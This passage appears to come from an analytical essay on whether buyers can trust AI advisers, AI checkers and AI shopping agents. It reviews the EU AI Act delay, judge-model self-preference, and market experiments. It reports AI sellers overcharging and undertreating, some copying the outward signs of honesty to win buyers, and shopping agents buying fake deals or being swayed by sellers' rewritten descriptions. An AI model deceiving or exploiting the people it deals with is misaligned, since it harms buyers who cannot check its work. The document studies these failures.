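The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard since the postponement, published in October 2026, covers how companies manage quality, not how well their systems perform. If a company meets the official standards, the law presumes that it complies with the matching requirements. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice instead, but following the code does not create the same presumption.

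Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only delayed the rules.

Cost is a particular concern for small companies. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. At the higher figure, a company with 100 customers would have to recover €404 from each, while one with a million customers would need only 4 cents. The Act has no general exemption for small sellers of high-risk systems, so it could leave buyers with safer products but fewer sellers.

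The delay also means that, until December 2027, an employer that buys software to sort job applications must decide largely for itself whether the software is good enough, and applicants bear the consequences of that decision.

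## Could AI systems judge other AI systems for the buyer?

An employer could use a second AI system to test AI software that sorts job applications. The second system could write a thousand fictional applications, vary only the applicant's age in each, and report how the software's scores changed.

A car owner who doubts her mechanic can ask another, but the extra diagnosis may cost more than an unnecessary part. An AI system can give a second opinion on a chatbot's answer in seconds, for a few cents at most. If every buyer had a cheap expert like this, buyers could check many qualities they now have to take on trust, and sellers would have to compete on them. Even an expert that missed some problems would help, because a modest rise in the chance of discovery makes cheating much less attractive to a company with a valuable reputation.

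### Trusting the checker

A buyer who cannot judge her AI adviser may be no better at judging a second AI system that checks it. She could get a third system to check the second, but then she would have to trust the third, and so on.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that people can easily misjudge an AI system that works for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a classified-ads market in which Claude models bought, sold and haggled on behalf of the company's employees. The market ran for a week in December 2025, and each of the 69 participants had $100 to spend. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models got better prices, and the people with weaker ones did not notice that they were losing out. They could not see what price a better agent would have got.

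The regress stops if the checker gives the buyer something she can confirm herself. For example, if the checker points to the line in a drug's leaflet that contradicts what the chatbot said, she can read the line and does not have to trust either system.

Independence also helps, because two systems that seldom make the same mistake will seldom agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two chatbots each get 10 percent of yes-or-no medical questions wrong:

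| Share of one chatbot's errors that the other also makes | How often they agree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If two chatbots make all the same errors, a patient who asks both learns nothing from the second, but their agreement will probably make her more confident.

An AI checker may not be independent of the AI adviser it judges. A company that sells both has little reason to let one expose the other's faults. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat the same popular myth. Training on people's approval may also lead the checker to favor the same flattering answers it led the adviser to give. A rival company has a motive to build a checker that finds faults, but the buyer learns little from a checker that condemns every product except the rival's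 own.

### AI models as judges

Researchers and AI companies already use models to grade other models' answers, because this is much cheaper than paying people. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices between two answers matched people's choices more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people matched each other. That agreement makes such a judge useful for predicting what users will like, but not for guarding against flattery, since users often like it.

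AI judges also tend to favor their own work. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models scored their own summaries of news articles higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. The better the researchers trained a model to recognize its own writing, the more strongly it preferred that writing. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges also favored other models whose mistakes resembled their own.

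Choosing a checker from a different company may not be enough. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models also shared many errors across companies.

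Shopping agents, AI systems that choose or buy products for people, often agree too. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* reports that when one agent chose a product, at least one other also chose it 73 percent of the time. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published the research. The figure alone cannot show whether the agents share a bias or all recognized a good product.

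### Markets in which AI systems buy and sell

A buyer could also let an AI system decide whether to deal with a seller at all. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested this using the laboratory market from 2011, in which only the seller knows whether a buyer needs the cheap treatment or the expensive one. The costs and values were the same as in 2011, but each market lasted only one round. Erlei ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, with people in every role, and with people buying from AI sellers instructed to maximize the seller's earnings.

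In the table, income is a share of the most each group could have earned, and it includes the 1.6 points each buyer received for staying out.

| | AI buyers who traded with AI sellers | People who traded with people | Income when people bought from people | Income when people bought from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 0% | 66% | 61% | 37% |
| Verifiability | 0% | about 66% | 65% | 39% |
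| Liability | 100% | 78% | 84% | 84% |

Without liability, no AI buyer traded in any simulation. The AI buyers expected sellers to cheat, and the AI sellers charged too much for buyers to accept that risk. For example, a buyer who pays 5 and always gets the cheap treatment is cured half the time, so her average gain is 0 (0.5 × 10 − 5), compared with 1.6 if she doesn't buy. Human buyers were more trusting, and they usually benefited from this when the sellers were also human, because only about 30 percent of those sellers intended to cheat anyone.

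The AI buyers were often right to be suspicious. Without safeguards, AI sellers told to maximize their own earnings always undertreated and overcharged. But when Erlei told the sellers to maximize the buyer's and seller's combined earnings, they chose the right treatment, and the AI buyers still stayed away because they could not see the instruction. The buyers could reason about a seller's motives, but they had no more information than a person would and could not examine the treatment. The experiment therefore tested AI as a negotiator, not as a checker of the seller's work.

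The sellers' behavior depended on the exact wording of their instructions. Under liability, sellers told to maximize combined earnings overcharged 92 percent of the time, since overcharging moves money from the buyer to the seller without changing their combined earnings. Sellers told to care only about fairness charged the honest price 98 percent of the time.

AI sellers could also copy the outward signs of honesty. Erlei gave some AI sellers data on 300 decisions by human buyers. Under verifiability, these sellers charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, prices that gave them no reason to cheat. About two thirds of human buyers traded with them, as many as with human sellers. The AI sellers gave all of those buyers the cheap treatment, whether or not it was the right one.

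In a further experiment, human sellers could choose an instruction for the AI system and let it trade for them, and most did. Even without safeguards, the share of buyers who traded rose from 66 percent when the instructions were hidden to 80 percent when buyers could see them. Income rose from 52 to 74 percent of the maximum. The share of buyers choosing an AI seller that maximized its own earnings fell from 53 to 11 percent, while the share choosing one that maximized combined earnings rose from 20 to 58 percent.

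This strongly supports the market view, because buyers rewarded a seller's regard for them as soon as they could see it. But Erlei guaranteed that the displayed instruction was the one in use. A real company could display one instruction and use another, or train a preference into its model that no instruction mentions. It would also have a motive to do so, because without safeguards, sellers earned the most when the AI system served only the seller and buyers did not know it.

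### The same markets with a newer model

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, reran the all-AI markets with GPT-5.1. In single-round markets without liability, most AI buyers again stayed out, and those that traded did not always choose sensibly. Under verifiability, all the buyers traded when sellers charged an average of 4 and 7 for the two treatments, prices that reward undertreatment. None traded when sellers charged 5 and 9, which earn sellers the same profit on either treatment.

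When the markets lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers began to trade. The table compares markets that had competition but no safeguards, and where buyers could not recognize sellers. The human figures come from the 2011 experiment, and earnings are in points per round.

| Sellers | Buyers who traded | Average price | Undertreatment | Buyer's earnings | Seller's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
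| People | 73% | 5.4 | 73% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated aim | 77% | 4.7 | 100% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1, own earnings | 67% | 3.9 | 100% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 4.4 | 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1, combined earnings | 100% | 3.4 | 6% | 6.2 | −0.8 |

AI buyers earned more on average than human buyers. Buyers gained the most when their AI sellers aimed for fairness or for the highest combined earnings. These gains came mostly from proper treatment, though lower prices helped. The other AI sellers undertreated even more often than people did, so better treatment cannot explain their buyers' smaller gains. Sellers that aimed to maximize combined earnings sold at a loss, which no business could keep doing. The human sellers' earnings look better partly because they received 1.6 points for any round they sat out, and the AI sellers did not.

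The figures on cheating are more reliable than those on earnings. If half of all problems are major, a buyer who pays 3.9 and always gets the cheap treatment should earn only about 1.1 a round, which is less than they would get by staying out. The 2.5 in the table suggests that these buyers happened to have unusually many minor problems.

Erlei and Meub conclude that the AI buyers looked mostly at prices and did little to punish cheating. Letting them recognize sellers had no consistent effect on their earnings. An AI buyer may fail to discipline sellers even if it can explain the market's rules perfectly.

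### AI as a shopping adviser

Shopping should be easier for an AI system than judging a hidden treatment, because the system can read the price and the shop's web address. But chatbots still recommend risky shops. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked three chatbots where to buy 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives the results, which The Verge first reported. Risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57 percent recommended it and 9 percent warned against it.

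Podqi defined risky sites broadly, including abandoned addresses that a fraudster might later take over as well as fake shops and sellers of suspected counterfeits (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12 to 7 percent between two rounds of testing in the same month. Podqi used prepared questions, so the results do not show how many shoppers lost money. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* counted only links that attackers controlled, and found them in 1.7 percent of answers. Both companies sell protection against such sites.

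Agents that complete the purchase themselves can make worse mistakes. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 shopping trips in which nine models bought an obviously fake deal 37 percent of the time. Claude Opus was the only model that never did. A shopper who reads about the test knows which agent to choose, but she could hardly have learned this from a few purchases of her own.

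Agents may also skimp on effort. In a test at McGill University, eight models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and looking at product details carried a cost (Nordqvist 2026, *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*). A shopper who sees only the purchase can't tell which details the agent skipped.

Sellers and shopping sites can influence an agent's choices too. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop with eight products on a page and randomly varied their positions, prices and labels. They tested three models that companies have since replaced:

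- An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent.
- A "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10 percent to about 8 or 9 percent, so the models were slightly wary of advertising.
- For two of the models, moving from the bottom row to the top was worth as much to a product as halving its price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.
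- When another AI system rewrote a product's description, its share of sales rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised the share by almost 24 points.

All three models preferred the top row, but they favored different columns. A shopper who asked two of them could partly correct for one model's column bias, but not for the shared bias toward the top row. If most shoppers used the same agent, sellers would have good reason to write their descriptions for that agent.

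When sellers make offers directly to AI agents, the speed of an offer can matter more than its quality. In the simulated market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI buyers accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never accepted the third.

Even an agent that serves its user faithfully can reveal to the seller how much the user would pay. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave AI agents a description of a shopper, such as a consultant who travels often, and had them discuss headphones with an AI seller. Another model then read the conversation and estimated the most the shopper would pay. The agent had no budget figure, yet the estimate rose by about a dollar for every extra dollar the shopper was supposed to be willing to pay. When the agent instead had a budget to keep secret and no description, the estimate rose by only 21 cents.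 Removing personal details from the conversations hardly helped, because the agent's questions and reactions also reflected what the shopper could afford. A seller could use such estimates to charge the shopper more, though the experiment did not test this.

### What an AI checker can test for a buyer

AI checkers are most useful when they do tedious work and leave evidence that the buyer can inspect. To check facts, they can open every source that a chatbot cites and quote the passage that supports or contradicts its answer. Disagreement between chatbots is also useful. If two chatbots give different prices for the same television, the shopper knows to check the shop's own page. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 220 shopping questions produced a repeatable factual conflict, according to a start-up that sells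 checks of product claims.

A second model can write tests for code and look for security holes. If it finds an input that makes the program fail, the customer can run that input herself. A clean report is weaker evidence, because both models may have missed the same flaw. A checker can also recount the visible tokens on a bill and compare sellers' charges for the same text, though it cannot count reasoning that the provider hides. It can also run the daily test of which model a reseller supplies.

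A consumer group could also test the checker by planting errors in a thousand answers from different companies' chatbots and publishing how many the checker caught for each company. Buyers would then have to trust the group rather than the checker, and they could see whether the checker was lenient toward its own maker's products.

Such a test is much less useful for checking loyalty. A checker can collect thousands of hotel recommendations, but it needs an impartial standard to compare them with, as a human researcher would. If it shares the chatbot's bias toward a particular chain, it may mistake that bias for good judgment. It will also have difficulty finding a bias that appears only in unusual circumstances, as did the AI auditor that could only chat with the models it investigated.

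Rare harms are hard to detect for a similar reason. An AI checker can hold a million conversations cheaply, but it still has to think of the situation that triggers the harm and recognize it when it occurs. Planting errors would not show the consumer group how well the checker does this, because the group can plant only the kinds of harm it already knows about.
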